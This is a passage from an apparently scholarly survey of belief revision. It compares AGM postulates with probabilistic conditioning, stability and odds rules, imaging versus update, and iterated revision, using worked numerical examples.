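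The composers example had the same structure, and Lin uses it against Preservation by giving the agent the news in two steps. After learning that Verdi and Bizet are compatriots, she still believes that Satie is French. She drops this belief when she learns next that Verdi and Satie are compatriots, although the new information is consistent with everything she believed. The odds rule reproduces this result only for some probabilities. Suppose that c is 5 and that her opinions about the three composers are independent.

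- If she is 90% sure of each composer's nationality, then after both messages "all French" is nine times as probable as "all Italian". She keeps her belief about Satie, which is what AGM requires.
- If she is 95% sure of Verdi, 85% of Bizet and 90% of Satie, the ratio is only about 2.7, and she drops the belief.

The result AGM gives is therefore reasonable for some agents and not for others. A postulate that applies to every belief set, whatever the agent's probabilities, can't be used to tell these agents apart.

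More general versions of the rule give each answer its own cut-off, or weight answers by how informative they are (quantum mechanics is more informative than "some other theory"). Lin and Kelly also prove a converse. If a corner-monotone rule tracks conditioning and gets its revisions from a plausibility order in Shoham's way, the order must come from cut-offs on the odds between pairs of answers. According to Mierzewski, they also showed that the logic of the resulting conditional beliefs is exactly System P, a standard set of rules for reasoning with defaults.

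Isaac Levi described a version of the rule in 1996 but rejected it because he saw no decision-theoretic justification for it. Lin and Kelly defend the rule because it makes qualitative revision agree with conditioning, a defence that will persuade only people who already want the two to agree.

### The stability rule after conditioning

The stability rule is sensible in Lin and Kelly's sense, so AGM revision can't track conditioning under it either. In the earlier case of three worlds with probabilities 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25 and r = ½, the agent leaves all three open. Suppose she then becomes certain that the third is not the actual world.

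| World | Before | After conditioning | Open after AGM revision | Open under the stability rule after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.67 | yes | yes |
| Second | 0.25 | 0.33 | yes | no |
| Third | 0.25 | 0 | no | no |

AGM revision only removes the third world. But after conditioning, the first world is more probable than the second, so it is stable by itself and the agent believes it is the actual world. That belief does not follow from her old beliefs and the news, so Inclusion fails, as it did when she remained uncertain.

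Lin and Kelly point out that, given Success, Inclusion amounts to a principle of reasoning by cases: if the agent would believe q on learning E and also on learning ¬E, she should already believe q. The agent in the table violates this principle. She would believe that the second world is not actual if she learned that the third is actual, and also if she learned that the third is not actual, but she has no opinion about the second world before learning either.

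Her probabilities make this look worse. "The second world is not actual" starts with a probability of 0.75, which falls to 0.67 when she learns that the third world is not actual. She starts to believe it just when it becomes less probable. A defender of stability can reply that belief should depend on how well a probability would hold up under further evidence, not on how high it is. Before she learned this, evidence excluding the first world would have lowered the proposition's probability to ½, but now no evidence consistent with the proposition can lower it.

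Mierzewski offers another excuse, which depends on how we read conditional beliefs. If they are plans that the agent knows she has, it is odd for her to wait for news that can't make a difference. If they only describe what she would believe after learning something, the oddity is smaller, because learning itself changes her situation.

Leitgeb prefers to fall back on the Humean thesis, which allows any stable set to be the agent's strongest belief. The set of possibilities that AGM revision leaves open is always stable for the conditioned probabilities, so AGM revision never violates the Humean thesis. Lin and Kelly credit Leitgeb with showing that this gives half of tracking, namely that whatever the agent believes after AGM revision, she would also believe if she conditioned and then applied the strict rule.

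This agreement requires a threshold that can change. Suppose three worlds have probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and an agent leaves only the first two open, which corresponds to a Lockean threshold of 0.75. If she learns that the third is false, AGM revision requires her to leave the same two open. Their joint probability is now 1, so her threshold has risen to 1. Mierzewski sees no reason to call that shift rational unless one already accepts the AGM postulates. The Humean thesis would equally allow an agent to believe only what she is certain of whenever she learns something new.

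### AGM revision as conditioning with lost information

Mierzewski (2020), in *Probabilistic Stability, AGM Revision Operators and Maximum Entropy*, considers an agent who no longer has her exact probabilities, but only a plausibility order or a belief set. Many probability functions would produce that state under the stability rule. She picks the one with maximum entropy, which is the most even of them and so adds the least information. She then conditions it on the news and applies the stability rule to the result. Mierzewski proves that revisions made this way are always AGM revisions.

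In the example with probabilities 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25, an agent who remembers only that all three worlds were open would assign probability 1/3 to each. When she learns that the third is not actual, the other two get 1/2 each. Neither is stable by itself, so she leaves both open, as AGM revision requires. An agent who remembers that the first world was twice as probable as the second believes, after learning the same thing, that the first is actual.

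This explains why AGM revision can be reasonable for someone who has only her beliefs to go on. The impossibility theorem still applies, because the agent conditions substitute probabilities, and her beliefs after the news can still differ from those her real probabilities would give her. The result also depends on the principle of maximum entropy, which gives equal probability to worlds that the order doesn't distinguish. As with any preference for equal weights, the probabilities it assigns depend on how finely we divide the worlds.

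### The revisions that the stability rule does produce

We can also keep the stability rule, let conditioning determine the agent's new beliefs, and study the revisions that result. These revisions agree with conditioning by definition, so the remaining question is whether we can describe them without mentioning probability. Mierzewski answered this question in 2025.

No plausibility order can match conditioning in the example with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. The agent believes that one of the first two worlds is actual but has no belief about which, so in any order that represents her beliefs, these are the only two worlds with no more plausible alternative. She then learns that one of these two is actual, which she already believed. Restricting the order to them leaves her beliefs unchanged, because neither is more plausible than the other. But conditioning raises their probabilities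 to 0.53 and 0.47, and she now believes that the first is actual. The example rules out partial orders like Lin and Kelly's as well as complete rankings.

These revisions satisfy Success and Subexpansion (logicians call the rule corresponding to Subexpansion Rational Monotonicity). To see why Subexpansion holds, suppose that S is the strongest stable set after the agent learns A, and that B is consistent with S. If she also learns B, the intersection of S and B is still stable, because she could have received any further evidence consistent with it together with B, and S would still have had a high probability. Her strongest belief therefore lies inside this intersection, so she keeps everything she believed after learning A.

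On the other hand, reasoning by cases fails, even in a weak form that holds for Lockean beliefs. Cut also fails, as the example with 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 shows. Cut is the rule that if the agent believes B given A, then she already believes given A anything she would believe on learning both A and B. System P contains both Cut and reasoning by cases. The odds rule thus satisfies Inclusion but not Preservation, while the stability rule satisfies Preservation but not Inclusion.

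Mierzewski describes the agent by a selection function σ, which gives for each possible piece of evidence E the set σ(E) of worlds she would leave open on learning it. For r = ½, and assuming that every world has positive probability, σ comes from the stability rule exactly when it meets five conditions:

- σ(E) is empty only if E is.
- σ(E) lies inside E.
- If σ(A) overlaps B, then σ(A ∩ B) lies inside σ(A) ∩ B.
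- If σ(A ∪ Xᵢ) = Xᵢ for each of several sets Xᵢ, then on learning that the actual world is in A or in one of the Xᵢ, she believes that it is in one of the Xᵢ.
- Her comparisons between worlds and sets obey a cancellation law.

The last condition matters most. If the agent would believe w on learning that the actual world is w or a member of X, then w must be more probable than X as a whole. If she would not believe it, then X must be at least as probable as w. These dispositions give a list of comparisons between single worlds and sets. If sets A₁, …, Aₙ are paired with sets B₁, …, Bₙ so that every world occurs equally often on the two sides, the total probability on the two sides must be equal. So if each Aᵢ is at least as probable as its partner on her list, none can be strictly more probable, and the condition requires the reverse comparisons to be on the list too. Dana Scott used a condition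 of this kind in 1964 to say when an ordering of propositions by likelihood can come from a probability function.

Mierzewski extends the theorem to every rational value of r and shows that different values produce different classes of revision. Whether the description counts as qualitative is debatable. It contains no numbers, but its cancellation law is arithmetic in another form, as Mierzewski partly concedes. The agent also has more to keep track of. With ten worlds, she must know the results of 90 comparisons between pairs for the odds rule, and 5,110 comparisons between a world and a set of others for the stability rule.

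### Belief relative to a question

Goodman and Salow try to keep what is attractive in both approaches. On their account, what someone believes relative to a question is closed under logic, has a high enough probability on her evidence, and depends on the answers' relative probabilities. The agent leaves open the most probable answers, adding them until their total probability reaches a threshold t, the same way Delgrande's agent chooses worlds.

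After new evidence, she conditions her probabilities and forms her beliefs from them in the same way as before, so the account tracks conditioning. Unlike on the Lockean view, she never loses a belief by learning something she already believes. Such evidence removes no probability from the answers she left open and can only remove it from the others, so the open answers still come first in the order and their total probability rises.

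Most of the other AGM principles fail, including Preservation and Inclusion, which also failed for Delgrande. Suppose three worlds have probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, and t = ½. The agent leaves the first two worlds open, but when she learns that the third is not the actual world, she comes to believe that the first is. This violates Inclusion, so no plausibility order can give her revisions either.

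Evidence that changes the relative probabilities of the answers, rather than only ruling some out, can even reverse a belief. Suppose the question is whether a patient is infected, t is 0.8, and the agent gives probability 0.95 to "not infected". A test is positive for every infected person and for 1% of the others. She believes that the patient is not infected, but she does not rule out a false alarm. If the test is positive, the probability of infection rises to about 0.84, and she now believes that the patient is infected.

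Surely she ought to respond this way, but doing so violates Preservation. If the question had included the test result, however, she would have believed from the start that it would be negative, and the positive result would have contradicted her beliefs. So whether Preservation applies to her depends on which question she was asking. If the evidence only excludes whole answers and leaves at least one of her open answers standing, a reversal like this is impossible, because the most probable of the remaining open answers is then the most probable answer overall.

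Goodman and Salow argue that their account compares favourably with its two rivals. One of these, Leitgeb's theory, is too cautious about a coin tossed until it lands heads. The probability that the first heads comes on the nth toss is 1/2ⁿ, and so is the probability that it comes later. A set of worlds is stable only if its least probable world is more probable than all the worlds outside it combined, so no limit on the number of tosses is stable. The agent therefore can't believe even that there will be fewer than a million tosses. On Goodman and Salow's account with t = 0.99, she believes that there will be at most seven.

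Their account also gives a better result when the traveller wonders about a fair coin in another city. Her question then has six answers instead of three, but the four on which the train is on time still come first, with a total probability of 0.80. At a threshold of 0.7 she still believes that the train will be on time, whereas under the stability rule she lost that belief once she considered the coin.

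The odds rule has the opposite fault, because it puts no lower limit on the probability of a belief. Suppose that c is 5, that one answer has probability 0.06, and that 94 others have 0.01 each. The first is six times as probable as any other, so the agent believes it, although she is 94% sure that it is false. To guarantee that a belief has a probability of at least 0.9 when there are 95 answers, she would have to raise c to 846. She would then need odds of 846 to 1 to believe one of only two answers. She can't lower c as answers are ruled out, because tracking depends on c staying fixed.

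### What each party has to give up

The theorem leaves several consistent positions, each with its own cost.

| Position | Tracks conditioning | Inclusion | Preservation | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief only in certainties | yes | yes | yes | Almost no everyday beliefs |
| Belief in the most probable answer | yes | yes | yes | Almost no suspension of judgement |
| Lockean belief without closure | yes | yes | no | Beliefs may be jointly inconsistent |
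| Odds rule (Lin and Kelly) | yes | yes | no | Some beliefs are improbable |
| Stability rule with conditioning | yes | no | yes | Reasoning by cases fails |
| Question-relative belief (Goodman and Salow) | yes | no | no | No plausibility order to revise with |
| Stability rule with AGM revision | no | yes | yes | Beliefs can lag behind the probabilities |

An AGM theorist who accepts uncertain beliefs is in the last row, and has to explain why an agent who knows that the first world is twice as probable as the second should ignore this when the third is ruled out. Mierzewski's maximum-entropy result explains this only for agents who have lost that information.

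She could instead reject the tracking condition, which assumes that beliefs are a function of probabilities. Levi denied this. If he is right, the right-hand side of the condition does not constrain the left. But then her degrees of belief no longer explain why she believes what she does, and she needs some other reason to give up one belief rather than another.

Insisting on tracking also has drawbacks for the Bayesian. Of the rules in the table that count uncertain opinions as beliefs and allow suspended judgement, only the odds rule lets her set her probabilities aside and revise by an order, and revising that way can lead her to believe something she thinks is almost certainly false. If she wants her beliefs to be both probable and closed, she has to return to her probabilities each time she learns something, which is the work that having beliefs was supposed to save her.

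## Whether imaging is the counterpart of update or of revision

The tracking condition presupposes that an agent who learns something about an unchanged world should condition on it. Writers disagree about whether imaging corresponds to update or revision. Katsuno and Mendelzon, in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it*, paired conditioning with revision and imaging with update, and many later writers do the same. Others, including Gärdenfors, use imaging for revision. Rens and Meyer note that Lewis himself never assigned it to either.

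### Local and global change

Lewis's two senses of a smallest change suggest that imaging corresponds to update and conditioning to revision. Conditioning preserves ratios across the whole distribution, while imaging treats each world separately. Eva and colleagues see the same contrast between AGM revision and KM update.

There is also an algebraic parallel. A mixture of two probability functions is a weighted average of them. Philippa's function, for instance, mixes certainty that only the book is on the floor, with weight 0.7, and certainty that only the magazine is, with weight 0.3. If we image each certainty on "the book is on the floor", "only the book" stays put and "only the magazine" becomes "both". Mixing the results with the old weights gives 0.7 and 0.3, which is also what we get by imaging her own function. Imaging always preserves mixtures in this way. Judea Pearl noticed that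 one of the KM postulates, Compositionality, has the same structure:

If [K] = [K₁] ∪ [K₂], then [K⋄p] = [K₁⋄p] ∪ [K₂⋄p]

Gärdenfors proved in 1982 that only general imaging preserves mixtures. General imaging uses a table of shares, in which T(v, w) is the share of v's probability that goes to w when the agent learns E:

P′(w) = the sum of P(v) · T(v, w) over all worlds v

The table depends on E but not on P, so averaging two probability functions and then applying the change gives the same result as changing each one and then averaging. The converse holds because any probability function on finitely many worlds is a mixture of functions that are each certain of one world. A rule that preserves mixtures is therefore determined by its results for those functions, and these results are the rows of the table.

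Conditioning fits the formula only if the share each world transfers to w is P(w | E), which changes with P. It therefore counts as a kind of imaging only if the shares may depend on the agent's probabilities. For a single agent at a single time, we can always choose shares that make the two rules agree. Bonanno confirms a similar finding for all-or-nothing beliefs, that revising one fixed belief set is much the same as updating it. The difference appears when the same rule has to work for several belief states.

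In *Imaging all the People*, Leitgeb describes two people who think a fruit basket holds an apple and a banana, just a pear, or just an apple. One gives these possibilities probabilities of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6, and the other gives each 1/3. They want to average their probabilities. Then they hear that there is no banana in the basket. If nobody has touched the basket, they should condition. If they think the speaker likes bananas and would have taken any that was there, they should image, which moves the probability of "apple and banana" to "just an apple".

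| Probability of an apple | Conditioning | Imaging |
|---|---|---|
| Each person changes opinion, then they average | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| They average, then change the joint opinion | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The two results for conditioning differ because the absence of a banana is evidence about whose opinion was better. The first person gave its absence probability 5/6 and the second gave it 2/3, so conditioning the average raises the first person's weight from 1/2 to 5/9. If the speaker would have taken a banana anyway, its absence favours neither person, so the weights should stay the same. Preserving mixtures is therefore right for a change that would have happened whatever the agent believed, but wrong for evidence. This is the best argument for the standard pairing, and it doesn't depend on any particular measure of closeness.

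### Testing the pairing on all-or-nothing beliefs

Eva and colleagues test the pairing by turning probabilities into beliefs with a Lockean threshold. They treat all four operations as theories of supposition. If we suppose that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, we conclude that someone else did, as we would if we learned that he didn't. If we suppose that Oswald *hadn't* shot Kennedy, we conclude that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed. Revision and conditioning are meant to model the first kind of supposition, and update and imaging the second.

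In the imaging half of the test, the agent images on p and believes whatever then has a probability of at least t. Eva and colleagues use Lewis's version, with a single closest world, and compare the results with the nine KM postulates. The table also shows which of the same postulates conditioning satisfies.

| KM postulate | In words | Imaging | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | The agent accepts p. | always | always |
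| Extensionality | The wording of p makes no difference. | always | always |
| Superexpansion | The same as for revision. | always | always |
| Consistency Preservation | If her beliefs and p are each consistent, so are her new beliefs. | always | if closed |
| Primeness | If she leaves one world open, "p or q" gives her nothing beyond what follows from her beliefs under p and under q together. | always | if closed and t is at most 0.618 |
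| Closure | Her new beliefs contain all their consequences. | if closed | if closed |
| Stability | Updating by something she already believes changes nothing. | if closed | if closed |
| Reciprocity | If she would believe q given p, and p given q, then p and q lead to the same beliefs. | if closed | if closed |
| Compositionality | She can update part by part, as above. | if closed | can fail even if closed |

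A belief set is "closed" here if it is consistent and contains everything that follows logically from it. For imaging, Eva and colleagues require this of a belief set that also contains conditionals of the form "if p were true, q would be true". Such a conditional is true at a world when q is true at the closest world where p is true.

Without closure, imaging can violate Stability. Suppose the threshold for belief is 0.8 and an agent gives 0.75 to "the heating is on and the room is warm", 0.05 to "the heating is on and the room is cold" and 0.2 to "the heating is off and the room is cold". She believes that the heating is on, but not that the room is warm. Then she hears that someone has made sure that the heating is on. If a cold room would have warmed up with the heating on, imaging raises the probability of a warm room to 0.95, and she now believes that it is warm. Her reaction is sensible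 even though she already believed that the heating was on, because she had not been certain of it.

Closure removes all such failures. To see why, suppose the agent believes exactly what is true at every world in some set A. The conditional "if p were true, q would be true" has the same probability as q after imaging on p, because imaging moves each world's probability to its closest p-world. So q passes the threshold after imaging exactly when she already believes the conditional, that is, when the closest p-world to every world in A is a q-world. The worlds she leaves open after imaging are therefore the closest p-worlds to the worlds in A, as KM update requires.

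This argument works at any threshold. Conditioning can destroy closure because it rescales probabilities, and it fits AGM in general only if beliefs are closed before and after and the threshold is at most 0.618. An agent who meets those conditions can leave at most two worlds open. The result therefore supports pairing imaging with update more strongly than pairing conditioning with revision, partly because imaging has a matching conditional. A similar defence of conditioning would need a conditional whose probability always equals P(q | p), and Lewis proved in 1976 that no such conditional exists except in trivial cases.

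### The crossed pairings

Eva and colleagues also test conditioning against update and imaging against revision. In both cases one central postulate fails, and closure doesn't restore it.

For conditioning, that postulate is Compositionality. Suppose that the threshold is 0.9 and that three people have these opinions:

| World | Ada | Ben | Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the book | 0.95 | 0 | 0.60 |
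| Only the magazine | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| Both | 0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Ada believes that only the book is on the floor, Ben believes that only the magazine is, and Cleo leaves exactly these two possibilities open. All three learn that the book is on the floor. Ada keeps her belief, and Ben concludes that both items are there. By Compositionality, Cleo should leave both of their conclusions open. But she conditions on the news, which raises her probability for "only the book" to about 0.97, so she believes it. If nothing in the room has moved, she is right to do so, since the news counts heavily against Ben's opinion. Eva and colleagues show that such cases arise at every threshold for belief between ½ and 1.

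Imaging can violate Preservation, the central postulate here, even when belief requires certainty. Philippa was certain that the two items were not both on the floor, but imaging on "the book is on the floor" gave "both" a probability of 0.3. Subexpansion, which generalises Preservation, fails too. If the threshold t is low and beliefs are not closed, imaging on one thing the agent believes can even make her believe the negation of another. Suppose "S and X", "S and not X" and "X and not S" each have probability 1/3, and t is 2/3, so she believes both S and X. If the closest S-world to the third world is "S and not X", imaging on S raises the probability of "not X" to 2/3, and she now believes it. Such reversals are impossible when t is above 2/3, whereas the limit for conditioning was 0.618.

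If beliefs are closed and the threshold is at most 0.618, only Preservation, Subexpansion and Compositionality separate the two rules. Eva and colleagues conclude that the standard pairing is correct.

### Imaging when the news had probability 0

Preservation applies only to news that is consistent with the agent's beliefs, so imaging's violation of it is no objection to imaging on news that had probability 0, where conditioning is undefined. Gärdenfors called imaging a general method of revision because it gives useful results in such cases, and Chhogyal and colleagues built their revision rules on it for similar reasons.

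Marchetti and Antonucci (2018), in *Imaginary Kinematics*, describe a swimmer, Celeste, who sees black birds on a lake. She thinks a bird there has a 0.7 probability of being a swan, that 95% of swans and 20% of other birds are aggressive, and that a fifth of the other birds are black. Since she is certain that all swans are white or grey, she gives a black bird a 0.2 probability of being aggressive. Then a sailor tells her that a tenth of the swans are black. Jeffrey's rule would have her divide by the 0 probability she gave to black swans. If she instead images, moving a tenth of the swans' probability to black swans with the same temperament, a black bird's probability of being aggressive rises to about 0.6. The sailor's news is about an unchanged world, and imaging handles it sensibly. Marchetti and Antonucci prove that, under certain conditions, their imaging rules satisfy all the standard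 postulates for revision.

We might therefore condition on information that had positive probability and image on information that did not. But this rule can violate Subexpansion. Suppose a courier is certain that a parcel is in locker 1 or locker 8 of a row, and gives each probability 0.5. He then learns that it is in locker 2, 5 or 7. If closeness is measured along the row, imaging moves half of his probability to locker 2 and half to locker 7. When he next learns that the parcel isn't in locker 2, he conditions and becomes certain that it is in locker 7. If he had instead learned in one step that it was in locker 5 or 7, imaging would have moved the half on locker 1 to locker 5, leaving him undecided between the two. The parcel hasn't moved, so it should make no difference whether he gets this information in one step or two.

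The problem arises because imaging gives each world its own ranking. AGM revision avoids it by using a single ranking for all the agent's responses. Imaging can therefore produce a result for any surprising evidence, but its results for different pieces of evidence may not fit together as revision requires.

### Expected distance imaging

Rens and Meyer propose a family of rules, expected distance imaging, that covers both kinds of change. Each p-world w receives probability from every world v, in proportion to a weight δ(w, v):

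P′(w) = (1/γ) · the sum of P(v) · δ(w, v) over all worlds v, if w is in [p]

P′(w) = 0, if w is not in [p]

The number γ makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The formula gives conditioning if δ is 1 when w and v are the same world and 0 otherwise, and it gives Lewis's imaging if δ is 1 when w is the closest p-world to v and 0 otherwise. Rens and Meyer's weights fall as the distance between worlds grows. For the four worlds in Philippa's room, one of their weightings gives 1 at distance 0, 2/3 at distance 1 and 1/3 at distance 2.

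They define two variants for revision and two for update.

| | Choose the open worlds first | Use the weights directly |
|---|---|---|
| Revision | AGM revision selects the worlds, and distance determines their probabilities. | Condition if p had positive probability; otherwise use distance. |
| Update | KM update selects the worlds, and distance determines their probabilities. | Use distance for all p-worlds. |

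The revision variants are retentive, meaning that no probability moves from one p-world to another. The direct update variant is relaxed, so probability is shared among p-worlds, and the other update variant also uses relaxed weights. Rens and Meyer reason that hearing the same fact twice about a static world adds no information, whereas a repeated signal from a changing world is further confirmation. Suppose an agent gives 0.7 to only the book being on the floor and 0.3 to both the book and the magazine being there, and then hears that the book is on the table. With one choice of weights, she gives 2/3 to neither item being on the floor and 1/3 to only the magazine being there. If she hears the same thing again, direct revision changes nothing, but direct update changes these probabilities to 0.55 and 0.45.

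The relaxed weights don't suit the kind of change that KM update describes. Suppose someone is certain that only the book is on the floor when the robot goes in to make sure that the book is there. The robot has nothing to do, so Stability requires her beliefs to stay the same. With weights of 1 and 2/3, the direct update variant gives 0.6 to "only the book" and 0.4 to "both". The other update variant leaves her certain, because KM update selects only the world she already believed in. But both variants go wrong for Philippa, who should end up with 0.7 and 0.3 but gets about 0.55 and 0.45. Further visits by the robot would move her probabilities toward 0.5 each. Rens and Meyer suggest that a strict probabilistic form of Stability may be too strong, but here it gives the right answer.

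They also report that they have no satisfactory probabilistic translation of Compositionality. The obvious candidate is preserving mixtures, but their update variants don't preserve them, because γ depends on the agent's probabilities. If we apply the direct variant to Philippa's two certainties separately and mix the results, "only the book" gets 0.52 instead of 0.55, and with the other variant it gets 0.7. So these variants lack the property that tied imaging to update. Rens and Meyer prove for all four variants that the result is a probability function, that p has probability 1 and that equivalent sentences give the same result. Both conditioning and Lewis's imaging meet these conditions whenever they are defined, so we cannot tell from these proofs which variant suits which kind of change.

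### When a change is also evidence

Observing a change often tells us something about how the world was before. *On Stochastic Belief Revision and Update and their Combination* (Rens 2016) gives an example from Boutilier in which an agent believes that a beaker contains acid. She dips litmus paper into it, which turns red in acid and blue in a base, and it turns blue. Update seems appropriate because the paper has changed, but KM update keeps the belief that the beaker contains acid and concludes that something extraordinary happened, such as a failed test. She should instead conclude that the beaker never contained acid. *A knowledge based framework for belief change part II* (1994) similarly warns that KM update depends on strong assumptions that may limit its use.

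Rens divides the change into two steps. The agent first works out which worlds each possible event could lead to from each world, and with what probability. She then weights every resulting world by the probability of her observation there and rescales. Suppose she gives acid a probability of 0.8 and the test fails 1% of the time. After the dip and before she looks, "acid and blue" has probability 0.008 and "base and blue" has 0.198. When she sees blue, the probability of a base rises to about 0.96. Imaging on "the paper is blue" would leave the probability of acid at 0.8 if the closest world differs only in the paper's colour.

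The prediction step is general imaging with a fixed table of shares, and the weighting step works like conditioning. According to Rens, Boutilier proved a qualitative counterpart, in which the agent first works out a new ranking from the possible events and then applies AGM revision to it. This supports the standard pairing, but it also means that an agent may need both rules to handle a single piece of news.

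We can also describe the process as conditioning if we make the news more specific. *A Characterization of Imaging in Terms of Popper Functions* (2000) proves that imaging on p always amounts to conditioning a Popper function on some proposition that entails p. In Philippa's case, this could be "the robot has made sure that the book is on the floor". If the robot was equally likely to come whatever was on the floor, conditioning on its visit keeps the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, which now belong to "only the book" and "both". But the theorem extends to any rule that meets some minimal requirements, so it shows little about imaging in particular. Leitgeb sees two drawbacks to this approach for the fruit basket. It needs a much richer set of possibilities, and the two people may receive the same message in both cases and have only the context to show them how to respond.

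### Revising statements about probability

*A Unifying Framework for Probabilistic Belief Revision*, by Zhuang, Delgrande and colleagues, shows that conditioning, Jeffrey's rule and imaging are all special cases of one operation, p-revision, which satisfies the six basic AGM postulates. This seems to contradict the standard pairing of imaging with update.

In their theory, the agent believes statements about probabilities. A statement can compare a sentence's probability with a number, as in "b has probability at least 0.5", or give the ratio or difference of two probabilities. Her belief set is a logically closed set of such statements. It need not determine a probability for every sentence, so she can have no opinion on some matters.

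P-revision follows a standard AGM construction called partial meet revision. When an agent learns a new statement, a selection function picks one or more of the largest subsets of her belief set that are consistent with it. She keeps what the chosen subsets have in common, adds the new statement and closes the result under logic. Zhuang and colleagues proved that these operations are exactly those that satisfy Closure, Success, Inclusion, Preservation, Consistency and Extensionality for probability statements. Their representation theorem does not cover Superexpansion or Subexpansion.

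To see how the familiar rules arise, take the observer who gives 0.4 to "only the book", 0.2 to "both" and 0.4 to "only the magazine". When she learns that the book is on the floor, she accepts the statement "b has probability 1". This contradicts her earlier statement that b has probability 0.6, so she must give something up. The result depends on what she keeps:

| Statement she keeps | Only the book | Both |
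|---|---|---|
| "Only the book" is twice as probable as "both". | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| "Both" and "only the magazine" together have probability 0.6. | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| "Only the book" is at most as probable as "only the magazine". | 0 | 1 |

Keeping the ratio gives conditioning, and keeping the total gives imaging. Zhuang and colleagues prove that suitable selection functions exist for Jeffrey's rule whenever it is defined and for every version of Lewis's imaging.

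The third row matches neither rule. Once b has probability 1, "only the magazine" has probability 0, so "only the book" must have probability 0 too. The observer becomes certain, without good reason, that both items are on the floor. This change is also a p-revision. The six postulates allow it because her statements determine a complete probability function. Any news that changes such a function contradicts it, so Inclusion and Preservation put no limits on the result. Satisfying the six postulates is therefore weak support for imaging, or for any other rule that starts from a complete probability function.

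Zhuang and colleagues also object to calling conditioning the probabilistic form of expansion. If b has probability 0.3 and the agent learns that it has probability 1, adding the new statement would make her beliefs inconsistent. This doesn't contradict the proof that conditioning expands the top, because that proof concerns the sentences of which she is certain, such as "exactly one item is on the floor". Conditioning never removes any of those, though it does remove statements like "b has probability 0.3".

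The standard pairing holds again when the agent's probabilities are incomplete. Suppose her only opinion about the room is that, with probability 1, exactly one item is on the floor. She then learns that b has probability 1. The two statements are consistent, so Inclusion and Preservation require her to keep both, and she becomes certain that only the book is on the floor. Conditioning every probability function that fits her original statement and gives b positive probability has the same result. Imaging does not, because it moves any probability those functions gave to "only the magazine" to "both". The basic AGM postulates therefore agree with conditioning here and exclude imaging. This result is correct if she has seen the book on the floor, but not if the robot has just put it there.

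## Repeated revision and the return of ruled-out worlds

Suppose someone tells Philippa that the magazine is on the floor and then admits to a mistake. AGM revision determines what she believes after the first report, but the postulates set no condition on her new plausibility order, so they allow almost any response to the correction. Conditioning constrains her too much, because it gives probability 0 to every world where the first report is false, and no later conditioning can raise that probability.

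A Popper function doesn't solve the problem by itself, because it covers only one revision. Philippa could condition the whole function on the news p, but the result would be undefined for every condition that contradicts p, and those are the conditions she needs.

### Four postulates for a second piece of news

Suppose Philippa ranks "only the book" and "only the magazine" together at the top, then "both", then "neither". She is told m, that the magazine is on the floor, and comes to believe "only the magazine". AGM lets her adopt any new order with that world on top, including one that puts "neither" second, "both" third and "only the book" last. If she is then told that the magazine is not on the floor, she concludes that nothing is on the floor. If she had been told this without first receiving the false report, she would have concluded that only the book was on the floor.

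Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, argued that the AGM postulates are too weak to protect conditional beliefs from such changes, and they proposed four more. Here K∗p∗q is the result of revising K by p and then by q. Darwiche and Pearl proved that, for AGM revisions, each new postulate is equivalent to the ranking condition in the last column.

| Postulate | In words | In the ranking |
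|---|---|---|
| DP1. If q implies p, then K∗p∗q = K∗q | Learning p makes no difference if more specific news follows. | The p-worlds keep their order among themselves. |
| DP2. If q implies ¬p, then K∗p∗q = K∗q | Learning p makes no difference if news that contradicts it follows. | The other worlds keep their order among themselves. |
| DP3. If p ∈ K∗q, then p ∈ K∗p∗q | If q would lead her to believe p, it still does after she has learned p. | A p-world that ranked above a ¬p-world stays above it. |
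| DP4. If ¬p ∉ K∗q, then ¬p ∉ K∗p∗q | If q would not lead her to reject p, it still does not after she has learned p. | A p-world that ranked at least as high as a ¬p-world still does. |

Philippa's strange new order violates DP2. It also violates DP3. Before the report, news that the items were in the same place would have led her to believe that both were on the floor, and so to believe m. After the report, the same news leads her to believe that neither is on the floor.

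The 1994 version of Darwiche and Pearl's postulates conflicted with AGM. According to Aravanis, Peppas and Williams, in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision*, the 1997 version removed the conflict by revising belief states instead of belief sets. A small case shows why this was necessary. Philippa leaves open "only the book" and "only the magazine", while Ruth leaves open "only the book" and "both". Both learn that only the book is on the floor, so they have the same belief set. Then they learn that this was wrong. By DP2, Philippa must believe "only the magazine" and Ruth must believe "both", and no rule that depends only on their shared belief set can give both answers. The non-uniqueness problem for probability functions led Lindström and Rabinowicz to a similar approach.

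After Philippa learns m, the four postulates fix the order of the two m-worlds and of the two ¬m-worlds, but they allow "only the book" either to stay above "both" or to drop below it. Boutilier (1995), in *Iterated Revision and Minimal Change of Conditional Beliefs*, proposes changing as few conditional beliefs as possible, which means moving the most plausible m-worlds to the top and leaving the rest of the order alone. "Only the book" then stays above "both". If Philippa next learns that it isn't only the magazine, she gives up m, although the new report is compatible with it. That seems too quick if she had good reason to believe m.

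DP2 has drawn criticism too. Delgrande and colleagues imagine someone who accepts a conjunction of a thousand claims and then discovers that one of them is false. DP2 requires her to believe exactly what she would have believed had she never accepted the conjunction, so she may lose the other 999 claims as well. Aravanis and colleagues prove that the four postulates are inconsistent, in a strong sense, with an axiom of Rohit Parikh's that protects beliefs that are irrelevant to new information. Hansson cites a result by Kern-Isberner and Brewka in which the postulates are compatible with a different requirement that protects irrelevant beliefs.

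### Ranks as orders of magnitude

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn divided formal epistemology into a probabilistic and a deterministic branch. In the 1980s he proposed a deterministic theory with arithmetic based on that of probability. A ranking function κ gives each world a whole number, 0 or higher, that measures how firmly the agent disbelieves it. At least one world has rank 0. The rank of a proposition is the lowest rank of any world where it is true, and the agent believes p when κ(¬p) is above 0. The conditional rank κ(q | p) is κ(p∧q) − κ(p).

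To accept p with firmness n, the agent changes the ranks as follows:

κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(p), if p is true at w

κ′(w) = κ(w) − κ(¬p) + n, if p is false at w

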